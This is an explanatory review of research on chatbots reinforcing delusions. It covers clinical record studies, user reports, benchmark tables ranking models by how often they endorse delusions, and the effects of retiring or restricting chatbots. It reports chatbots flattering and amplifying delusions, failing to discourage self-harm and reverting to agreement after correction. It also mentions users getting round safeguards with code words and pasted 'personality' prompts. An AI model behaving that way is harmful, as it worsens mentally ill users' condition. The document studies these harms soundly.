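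It is less clear what the score measures. Shimgekar and colleagues trained the classifier to tell posts in the mental health forums from posts elsewhere. Some of those forums are about depersonalisation, a feeling of being unreal or detached, and one is about excessive daydreaming, neither of which is a delusion. A conversation that stayed on the subject of feeling unreal could score highly even as the speaker became less sure of any false belief. The researchers checked the scores against human ratings and found 76% agreement, but the raters, like the classifier, saw only text.

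Dohnány and colleagues ran a smaller simulation of their own loop, using 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. The same language model played both the user and the chatbot. They told the simulated users how paranoid to be and gave the chatbot one of six conversational styles, from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a model that readily adapts to whatever text it receives, but people may adapt much less.

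Simulated users have no family to call, don't lose sleep, and can't get bored and leave the conversation. Nobody can measure whether they believe anything, either. Morrin makes a similar point about real transcripts, which may look alike even when one writer is agitated and certain and the other is calm and open to doubt. Neither simulation included a human partner or a forum, so we can't use them to estimate how much worse a chatbot is than those alternatives.

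### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

The study of 215,712 patients' records, mentioned at the start, is much closer to clinical reality. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had seen more patients with delusions about AI, so Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues searched the records of everyone who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI, narrowed the results to patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read those records themselves, according to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study (Lee, 2026).

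This left 73 patients. The researchers judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. The remaining 17 used chatbots for ordinary purposes.

Psychiatric News reports that the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), meaning that it worsened symptoms the patient already had. It was the object of the delusion in six cases and a catalyst, setting off new symptoms, in only three. Accounts differ on the last case. Лищук (2026), in the Russian news report *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, lists the chatbot as a co-author, meaning that it and the patient built up a harmful story together over many exchanges. Lee lists the case as unclassified.

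The loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe sounds most like co-authorship, yet the researchers found at most one example. The low count may reflect what medical records leave out more than how chatbots behave. A psychiatrist's notes might mention that a patient had been talking to ChatGPT about a mission from God, but they would rarely include the conversation, and without it nobody can tell what the patient and the chatbot each contributed.

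Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it and 18% of the ordinary users. Only three of the 28 were catalyst cases, so for at least 14 of the 17, the researchers did not think the chatbot had started the illness. Sheffield's explanation is that early psychosis is confusing and people in it are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot can always provide.

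Another explanation is that doctors interview new patients at length, so they may be more likely to hear about chatbots from someone in a first episode than from someone they have treated for years. The patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use were also younger, possibly because younger people use chatbots more.

The true number is probably higher than 28, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. The percentage looks small because most people who receive mental health care don't have psychosis, and it would be larger as a share of patients who do.

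Still, the reported cases are too few to call an epidemic. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist quoted in the Harvard Gazette, expected a wave of such patients after reading about them in the news but did not see one. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

### Did GPT-4o make it worse?

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy. The study covered about 17 months before the release and 23 after, so the monthly rate of cases was about four and a half times as high after the release.

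If a more agreeable model produced more cases, that would be good evidence that agreement does harm, but cases may also have increased because many more people were using chatbots by then. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, according to figures that Morrin and colleagues cite. If use among Vanderbilt's patients grew four- or fivefold between the two periods, the risk for each user may not have changed. Doctors may also have started asking about chatbots once newspapers began to report on them. Only 54% of the 28 patients had used ChatGPT, according to Лищук, so GPT-4o can't account for every case.

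The Human Line Project's reports show a similar pattern. In most of the 86 that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and that month it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. However, the survey opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report recent experiences, so the same cluster could have appeared without any change to the model.

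A better test would compare users of more agreeable chatbots with users of less agreeable ones during the same months, since models differ in how readily they go along with delusions. Neither set of cases is large enough for that comparison.

### Why OpenAI's figure is higher

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Lee. That is more than five times the Vanderbilt percentage. It would mean about 490,000 people a week if ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, the number Dohnány and colleagues give.

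It would be a mistake to conclude that Vanderbilt's doctors missed four cases out of five. The two figures count different things among different people:

| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the total | Patients receiving mental health care at one medical centre, whether or not they used chatbots | People who used ChatGPT in a given week |
| Who counts as a case | Patients with diagnosed psychosis that, in the researchers' judgement, a chatbot had worsened | Users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania |
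| Period | More than three years | One week |
| Did the chatbot contribute? | Yes, in the researchers' judgement | Not considered |

Among hundreds of millions of people, many will have psychosis or mania whatever chatbots do, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure would include a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and asks for help with a letter to his landlord about a transmitter he believes is in the wall. It might also include a novelist writing a delusional villain, if fiction was misclassified as belief. It would leave out anyone who was ill but whose messages that week showed no sign of it.

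The company's estimate is more useful as a measure of how many people a small improvement in chatbots' replies would reach. If it is even roughly right, chatbots have conversations with a very large number of people who may be losing touch with reality. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* reports that OpenAI designed newer versions to reduce such conversations. The head of the university's psychiatry department welcomed this but doubted that it would be enough.

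Neither figure measures how much harm a chatbot's agreement does. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many people have a chatbot agree with their delusions, and how much worse they then fare than similar people who don't.

### An old illness with a new theme

Sceptics argue that chatbots make delusions no worse, because only the theme has changed. The chatbot's part can be hard to isolate. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient who had both AI psychosis and drug-induced psychosis.

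The Vanderbilt study provides a rough test, because half of its 56 patients with delusions involving AI or chatbot-related psychosis fit the sceptics' description. Their delusions were about AI, but as far as the records show, they had not talked to it. If chatbots contributed only a theme, the patients who did use them should have looked much the same. Лищук reports no significant difference between the groups in earlier psychiatric admissions, medication or suicide attempts, but the chatbot users were about twice as likely to be in a first episode. This is some evidence that the groups differ, though age and the longer interviews that new patients receive could explain it.

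The sceptics' comparison with radio is also weak because a chatbot replies. Futurism reports on a paper arguing that endless personalised conversation may help to construct a delusion. This is a good reason to expect chatbots to affect delusions differently from radio, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

Individual cases can't settle it either. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, adds that she had worked on language models and hoped that one could bring back her dead brother in digital form. The chatbot assured her that she was "at the edge of something". It seems a likely trigger, but she had also been going without sleep, which can help bring on psychosis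 or be an early sign of it.

If the sceptics are right that no chatbot has ever triggered psychosis in a healthy person, that would rule out three of the 28 Vanderbilt cases. It would leave the 18 in which the chatbot acted as an amplifier. Those patients were by definition already ill, but a longer or more severe episode, or the loss of a job someone would otherwise have kept, is still harm that a different reply might have prevented.

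Strengthening a mildly delusional belief can also turn it into a clinical problem. Mehta and colleagues note that many people in the general population hold mildly delusional ideas. Whether a delusion is clinically serious depends on how firmly the person believes it, how much it distresses them and how much of their time it takes up. A man who occasionally wonders about the neighbours' porch light doesn't need a psychiatrist, but he might if a chatbot helps him think about it for six hours a night.

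So the sceptics must make the stronger claim that agreement doesn't make existing delusions worse. The evidence suggests that it does, but doesn't prove it. Vanderbilt's researchers inferred from doctors' notes that chatbots had amplified delusions, but they couldn't see how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. The chat logs are consistent with the user and chatbot influencing each other, but they could also, at least in part, show a chatbot reflecting a worsening illness. Morrin proposes linking transcripts that patients donate to their health records, and running supervised experiments in which low-risk volunteers talk to more and less sycophantic chatbots, then report how certain they feel and how they slept.

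### Months instead of minutes

Among the 84 Human Line Project reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, with the middle half between six weeks and nine months. In Innsbruck, by contrast, nearly half of the patients had gone from first thought to suicide attempt within ten minutes. That interval covers only part of a crisis, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

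These durations roughly fit a constant half-life of four months, so the same calculation used for suicidal crises can be applied here. If finding another source of agreement takes a week, about 96% of people in such an episode will still be unwell by then. If it takes a month, 84% will be. Delay therefore does little to reduce the number of people with delusions who can switch, though it may account for much of the benefit of restricting access to a bridge.

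A month without a chatbot's agreement would shorten people's exposure to it. If the harm grows with each month of agreement, that month would prevent about a sixth of the harm, even if everyone who was still ill then found a perfect substitute.

The four-month median is only a rough guide. In 30 of the 185 reports, the symptoms had not yet ended, so some of the durations are incomplete. People whose symptoms passed in a few days are also less likely to fill in a form, which would make the median too long. "Symptoms" included anxiety and other problems as well as delusions. A quarter of the durations were six weeks or less, which is consistent with the short, acute psychosis that Nielsen and Osler suspect in many cases.

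The median length of chatbot use was twelve months, three times the median length of symptoms. The two medians come from different subsets of the reports, but they suggest that many people had been talking to a chatbot for months before their symptoms began. During those months, a user has no delusion to defend and no reason to look for someone who shares it. If the chatbot tells the man who asks about the porch light on the first evening that the sensor may be faulty, he may simply replace it.

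## Where users could turn when one chatbot stops agreeing

Suppose the man with the porch-light theory has been talking to an agreeable chatbot for six weeks when its developer retrains it, and it now suggests a faulty sensor. He can accept that explanation, argue with it, or open a rival chatbot in another tab. How much the retraining helps him depends on how likely he is to switch (s) and how readily the rival agrees with him (r). Researchers have tested more than two dozen models in ways that give a rough idea of r, but there is much less evidence on s.

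### How readily other chatbots agree

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations to 16 models. The conversations came from 18 of the people in Moore and colleagues' earlier study of chat logs, and most were with GPT-4o. The researchers took excerpts of up to 20 messages. At each of the user's turns, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and collected its reply. They then set the reply aside and moved on to the next real message, so every model faced the same conversation. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed a delusion.

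The table shows the share of each model's replies that endorsed a delusion, across 50 stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had endorsed one. The last column divides each model's share by GPT-4o's.

| Model | Company | Replies endorsing a delusion | Relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 62.3% | 1.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 61.9% | 1.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 59.8% | 1.63 |
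| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 47.7% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 36.7% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 32.1% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 32.1% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 19.4% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 18.5% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 15.2% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 12.3% | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.9% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 9.0% | 0.25 |
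| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 4.0% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.2% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 0.2% | 0.01 |

If harm is proportional to the number of replies that endorse a delusion, the last column gives an estimate of r for someone who leaves GPT-4o. A person who switched to Grok 4.20 would get 70% more of these replies than before, while one who switched to Claude Opus 4.7 would get about a third as many. Suppose GPT-4o stopped endorsing delusions altogether and half of its users switched to another chatbot. The restriction would prevent 83% of the harm if they all chose Claude Opus 4.7, but only 15% if they all chose Grok 4.20.

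Small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, because the judging model matched human raters on only about 80% of messages. The estimate of r also depends on what counts as reinforcement. The researchers also scored a broader group of behaviours, including claiming to be sentient, exaggerating the chatbot's abilities and bringing in metaphysical themes. On that measure, GPT-4o scored 50.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, so r for GPT-5.4 rises from 0.03 to 0.31. For Grok, r falls from 1.70 to 1.39. Nobody knows which measure tracks harm more closely.

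GPT-4o is an uncertain baseline. The original replies in these stretches endorsed a delusion 85.4% of the time, against 36.7% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again. Some of that gap arises because they picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at a bad reply will usually look better. But they also tested a version from November 2024, and ChatGPT later used newer versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI never gave developers a fixed copy of the last of them, as Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. If those newer versions agreed more readily than the one tested, every r in the table is too high.

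### One script sent to fifteen models

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested 15 chatbots over a longer period. In November and December 2025 they sent each one the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user. He begins with stress at work and a question about online tracking. He then notices adverts that match his conversations, sleeps badly, and starts to wonder whether algorithms are steering his friends, coworkers and family. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as ordinary questions or as signs of a mental health problem.

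| Model | First day it treated the messages as a possible mental health problem | Days, out of 30, on which it did so firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 | 0 |
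| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues describe four potentially harmful patterns. The four models in the last row became steadily more supportive as the user got worse, and never suggested that he might be unwell. The models from Claude Opus 4.1 down to Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the problem late, and most of them wavered. The GPT-5.1 models detected it but never advised a break from the chatbot. The researchers thought Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted too early, because it treated the user as a patient when he had reported little more than stress, well-matched adverts and one bad night. An earlier date in the table is therefore not always better.

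Versions of one company's chatbot differ as much as chatbots from rival companies. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, recognised it on day 6. A user who wants more agreement might find it in an older model from the same developer.

Only four models appear in both studies, but they rank in nearly the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least agreeable in each, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most, and GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in between. This is reassuring because the 30-day script resembles someone who has used one chatbot from the start, while the replayed conversations resemble someone who moves to a new chatbot in the middle of a delusion and brings the earlier conversation along.

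The user could not react to the chatbot's replies in either test. A real person whose chatbot suggested a doctor on day 5 might not have sent the message scripted for day 6. Each model also went through the 30-day script only once, so a second run might have given different dates.

Many of these models are already out of everyday use. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, though developers could still use both through its API, which connects other software to the models. GitHub (2026) retired Claude Opus 4.1 from its coding assistant in February and suggested Opus 4.6 instead. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* shows that GPT-5.5 has succeeded GPT-5.4, and the other companies have newer models too. So the scores are better evidence of how widely chatbots vary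 than of which one agrees most today.

### People who might agree instead

Nobody appears to have scored forums, friends or clinicians in this way, so any value of r for them is a guess. The table is a judgement about what each usually offers someone with a delusion.

| Source | Availability | Fit to this person's belief | Willingness to agree for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agreeable chatbot | At once, day or night | Close, since it builds on whatever the user writes | High |
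| Forum for people who share the belief | Always open, but replies take time | Partial, since members have their own versions | Limited, since members argue, tire and want to discuss their own cases |
| Friend or relative | Some of the time | Knows the person well but seldom shares the belief | Low |
| Clinician | By appointment | Attends to the person without endorsing the belief | None |

The philosopher Lucy Osler makes a similar comparison in *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (Nautilus, 2026). She points out that she carries a chatbot in her pocket, but not "a cult tailored to agree with me". Osler thinks a delusion shared between people usually takes a lot of effort or bad luck to develop. Even people who reinforce a false belief have their own view of the world, whereas a chatbot conversation always centres on the user.

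On this argument, r is below 1 for most forums. It could be higher for a few, because a human ally can add their own fears, visit in person or urge someone to act.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work and preferred the way GPT-4o talked. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. This is the closest any withdrawal has come to testing what happens when a chatbot stops agreeing, because users kept ChatGPT but lost a version known for pleasing them.

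Few users were still choosing GPT-4o just before OpenAI retired it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users on any given day, which is at most 900,000 people a day if ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. The percentage understates how many people preferred the model, because users without a subscription could no longer select it.

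No study appears to have counted how many of these people moved to another company. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model sort them by subject. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to sort, 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. In 28% of the posts with a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that nothing else was equivalent.

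The 2.3% figure does not show that s is low. Wu draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to an unwelcome change, leaving (exit) and complaining (voice). A protest hashtag collects complaints, and someone who moved to a rival in August and was happy there had little reason to keep posting.

The protesters were also an unusual group. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from just 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Attachment to a chatbot is not a delusion, and people with delusions may behave differently when their chatbot changes.

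*Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, reports where some of them moved a companion from ChatGPT. Two chose Grok, and one each chose Claude, Gemini, the French chatbot Le Chat and a model on their own computer. Many interviewees said the companion itself encouraged the move, whereas a bridge or pesticide cannot encourage people to turn elsewhere.

The replayed conversations give a rough average r of about 1.15 for the four people who went to Grok, Claude or Gemini, using the scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that value, restricting GPT-4o would do more harm than good if over 87% of its users moved to these chatbots in the same proportions. Four people are far too few to show where most users go. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) reports that users advising one another before the final withdrawal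 mostly recommended Claude. If others took that advice, r would be between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide, the company came under legal and regulatory pressure. It first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then ended their open-ended chats in late November 2025. These users lost the main activity, so the change was more like closing a bridge than making household gas less poisonous.

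Where the teenagers went is also unknown. Some may have stayed, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes how easy it is to sign up with a false age. In the formula, those users count as having switched, with an r of 1, because they still have the original source.

The ban also left users with whatever need the chats had met. Users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) accepted sensible limits and the removal of sexual material, but objected that many teenagers used these apps for comfort, creativity and help through difficult moments. A teenager who has lost all of that has a strong reason to look for another chatbot, so s is probably higher for a ban than for retraining.

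### Distress after a change

No study appears to have followed users' mental health after a chatbot became less agreeable or disappeared. The closest evidence is about the language people used on Reddit. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when companies changed or withdrew chatbots that people used for companionship, including both cases above. For 19 of these, it analyses about 7.1 million posts and comments from related forums, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after.

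In the average case, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10% at the time of the change. The odds of suicidal language rose by 12%, but the uncertainty range runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Stressed language rose by 6% and then began to decline.

The researchers didn't measure psychosis, and their results could come from a change in who was posting. An angry or grieving user may post on a forum for the first time in months on the day a model disappears, which changes the average even if nobody's health has changed. For most kinds of model change, the researchers included only cases that had provoked visible complaints, so the results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update.

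Still, a restriction may cause harm that 1 − s × r leaves out. Do and colleagues found that suicidal language rose more, by 46% in the odds, when a change took away something users needed to keep the relationship going. They counted the removal of GPT-4o as such a change, but not an earlier update that altered the model's manner and left it in place. Retraining that preserved a chatbot's memory and voice might therefore cause less distress than withdrawing the chatbot. However, they also counted every case in which a company narrowed what a chatbot would discuss, so keeping the product running is not enough by itself to avoid the larger rise.

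### What makes moving easy or hard

Opening another chatbot is quick and often free, but moving a long relationship to it takes more work. In 2026, new rules in China led several companies to close or restrict AI companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 discussions of these changes on the social media app RedNote. Users copied out chat histories and character descriptions, asked companions to summarise their own personalities, and loaded this material into other services. They also shared instructions, which made moving easier for later users. But some felt they were talking to someone else afterwards, even when the memories had carried over.

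Other users have no such difficulty, because they think of the companion as separate from the company that runs it. One person quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) wrote of moving to a companion app, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." An interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* found their companion on Grok much the same as before, only "a little less poetic".

Copying a conversation history into another chatbot can also make that chatbot more likely to agree. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 behaved worse when it was given more of the original conversation. An additional 100 messages raised its score on the broader measure of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points. With 350 more, the share of replies to users expressing suicidal thoughts that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. So r is probably higher for a man who pastes in six weeks of notes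 about a porch light than for one who starts afresh.

Some users get the old replies back without switching chatbots. People in *Large Language Lovers* repeated particular phrases to bring back a companion's personality after an update, and one wrote "glow" for "love" to avoid triggering the safeguards. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) quotes someone who believed a companion had survived the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A count of people who switched to rivals would miss these users, some of whom may be getting as much agreement as before.

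The biggest obstacle may be that a person with a delusion thinks the belief is true, so they have no reason to look for a chatbot that will flatter it. The man with the porch light might take the new answer as an honest second opinion. If he then checked it with another chatbot and that one also suggested the sensor, the check would help him. Or he might decide that the company had censored the truth and keep trying products until one confirmed his theory. His search would then end at the most agreeable chatbot he could find, and r would be well above the average for all chatbots.

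How easily users notice the change also matters. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o, and the replacement sounded different in every conversation. Retraining that affected only replies to delusions would be harder to notice. People who started using the chatbot after the retraining would have nothing to compare it with, so s should be lowest among them. Many people in the Human Line Project's reports had used chatbots for months before their symptoms began, so these new users could make up a large share of future cases.

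### When several companies act together

Suppose that half of the people whose chatbot stops agreeing with them move to a source that is 60% as reinforcing, perhaps a mixture of forums and less agreeable chatbots. Then 70% of the benefit remains (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70). This figure applies only to one company's users, so the harm prevented overall depends on the share of vulnerable users the change covers.

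In this example, a chatbot's agreement would harm each of 100 people equally. Forty use company A's chatbot, 30 use B's, 20 use C's, and 10 use small services. The table compares A acting alone with all three large companies acting together.

| Who stops agreeing | People covered | s | r | Harm prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 28 |
| A, B and C, and few people move | 90 | 0.25 | 1 | 67.5 |
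| A, B and C, and half still move | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 45 |
| A, B and C, and half move to something worse | 90 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 |

Acting together usually prevents much more harm because it covers more people and leaves them fewer places to go. The last row is an exception because the chatbots that remain after the large companies act are the ones whose makers chose not to, and these may be the most agreeable. Joint action still does better than A alone as long as s × r stays below about 0.69. That seems likely, since it would be surprising if half of all users went looking for an obscure service.

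One large company that refuses to join can do damage out of proportion to its size. Suppose A and B act but C does not, and C is as agreeable as Grok was in the test. If half of A's and B's users move to C, the restriction prevents only 10.5 of 100 units of harm, less than A prevented by acting alone in the first row. C is well known and easy to switch to, so s could easily be that high.

Competition makes it hard for a company to make its chatbot less agreeable before its rivals do. Osler says that OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic with GPT-5, heard from users that it seemed "lobotomized", and quietly made it more agreeable again within weeks. A company has less to fear from such complaints if its rivals have made the same change.

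In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to several chatbot developers at once, demanding safeguards to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs" (quoted by Moore and colleagues). The letter had less force than a law, and its effect was at best uneven. The versions of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 in the replayed conversations date from the following March, and Grok endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4. If every large company matched GPT-5.4's score, r between them would be 0.03, and 97% of the benefit would remain even if everyone switched. On the broader measure, 69% would remain.

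China has gone further, with national rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. They forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence, and they ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. The rules address companionship, not delusions, but they show how wide coverage works in practice. Yuan and colleagues report that some companies withdrew their companions, while others adjusted theirs and kept them running. Users moved to the remaining services, to models available through an API, and to models on their own computers. Other Chinese services were subject to the same rules, so users who switched to one could lose their companion again. The researchers did not try to count how many people took each route.

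Models that run at home are the hardest to cover, because a company can't retrain copies people have already downloaded. Setting one up takes equipment and skill, which should keep s low. These models also aren't necessarily more agreeable. Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on a good home computer, endorsed delusions a quarter as often as GPT-4o. But it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the replies where that was called for, compared with 30% for GPT-4o and 70% for GPT-5.4, so a suicidal user who switched to it could be worse off even if it agreed with them less.

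## Refusing, disagreeing or staying in the conversation

A developer whose chatbot stops validating delusions has to decide what it should do instead, and that choice affects how many people leave. The chatbot could respond to the man with the porch-light theory in four main ways.

| What the chatbot does | What he might see | What he loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the chat or bans him | A notice that his account is closed | Everything he used it for |
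| Refuses the subject | "I can't discuss your neighbours' lights" | The topic he most wants to talk about |
| Contradicts the belief | "Nobody is signalling to you" | Agreement, and perhaps the sense of being heard |
| Stays and sympathises, without endorsing the belief | "That sounds frightening. Have you been sleeping?" | Agreement |

Banning a user with delusions from a chatbot resembles closing a bridge to prevent suicides, because the user must go elsewhere or go without. Responding with sympathy but not endorsing the delusions is closest to removing carbon monoxide from household gas, because the user keeps the chatbot's company and its help with everything else.

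The formula 1 − s × r needs another term here, because people who stay with a sympathetic chatbot may still come to some harm, for example by talking to it until dawn. If q is the harm that remains for them, as a share of what the chatbot did to them before, then:

share of harm prevented = 1 − s × r − (1 − s) × q

Suppose a ban sends half of the users to an equally agreeable rival while the rest give up chatbots. Then s is 0.5, r is 1 and q is 0, so the ban prevents 50% of the harm. Now suppose that a sympathetic chatbot loses a tenth of its users to that rival, and those who stay suffer a fifth of the harm they otherwise would. This approach prevents 72% of the harm. If those who stay suffered half of the harm, it would prevent only 45%, less than the ban. These figures are invented, but they show that keeping users in the conversation is only worthwhile if the conversation becomes much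 safer.

### Where the gas comparison breaks down

Natural gas cooked food as well as coal gas had, so householders had no reason to miss the carbon monoxide. Users may come to a chatbot partly for its agreement, so they are more likely to notice its absence. In this respect chatbots are closer to OxyContin, because the reformulated pill removed the effect that people who crushed it wanted. The similarity probably depends on the user, since someone who mainly wants a theory confirmed has more reason to leave than someone who came for company, which a sympathetic chatbot can still provide.

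Gas companies also didn't need to know which households were at risk, because they changed the supply for everyone, whereas a chatbot has to detect a delusion before it can respond differently.

The new gas also stayed safe, whereas a chatbot can slip back into agreeing. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried several corrections partway through conversations with simulated users, such as telling the model to be honest. Each one produced open disagreement, but within a few turns the models were affirming the delusion again. They correctly criticised the same claims outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a brief correction can't outweigh all the model's earlier agreement, which would fit the flywheel that Mehta and colleagues describe. The experiment was small, used mostly one model, and did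 not test that explanation.

### What clinicians advise

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, says in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* that if you tell people with delusions straight away that they are completely wrong, the most likely result is that "they'll withdraw from you and become more socially isolated". In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, he advises relatives not to judge the person or encourage the belief, and to suggest breaks from the chatbot.

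Guidance for professionals is similar. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging how real the experience is to the person without agreeing with the belief, and steering them towards coping, safety and professional help. It cites acute care research that found psychiatrists ask about a belief and its emotional effect but question its truth only cautiously, because the patient may become defensive and the relationship may break down.

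Contradicting a delusion could also directly increase substitution, which is s in the formula. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, consulted five psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven criteria for a safe reply to someone with psychosis. A reply fails if it either validates or challenges the delusion. Challenging it counts as a failure partly because the user may then search for more information to justify the delusion.

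Not all researchers accept this rule. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) scored chatbots' replies to a fictional deluded user and counted challenging the belief or offering alternatives as safe. One highly rated model, GPT-5.2, told the user that seeing his reflection act independently was a "known and documented symptom". Reese and colleagues would fail that reply because they think labelling a belief as a symptom is stigmatising and likely to put people off treatment. They might also fail a chatbot for suggesting a faulty sensor, although Carlbring and Andersson recommend offering another explanation.

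The disagreement may matter less early on. When the man first asks about the porch light, suggesting the sensor is a natural answer. After he has kept records for six weeks, the same suggestion contradicts something he is sure of, and asking how he has been sleeping may be a better start.

Almost none of this advice comes from experiments on single replies. Trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis test a course of sessions with a therapist, who has weeks to build trust before questioning anything. A chatbot user can leave after one unwelcome sentence. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people with delusions to a chatbot that contradicts them or one that sympathises, and compared how many left.

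There is even less evidence about refusing to discuss the subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how language models refuse requests in general. Ninety per cent of refusals were explicit, only 3% began with a softening explanation, and none contained a hedge. People usually soften a refusal to spare the other person embarrassment. A user who already suspects a cover-up could easily take an abrupt refusal as confirmation, though the study did not test this.

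### Sympathy that turns into agreement

Sympathising without endorsing a belief is difficult, and some chatbots fail at it. Aquilina and colleagues used 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users, whose delusions included a sentient AI and a spiritual mission. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations, with and without the delusion. Both versions opened with the same small talk and became more distressed on the same schedule. In the last four turns, the user mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone else. Any large difference between the chatbots' replies to the two versions should therefore be due to the delusion. The full study covered six chatbots and 4,200 conversations.

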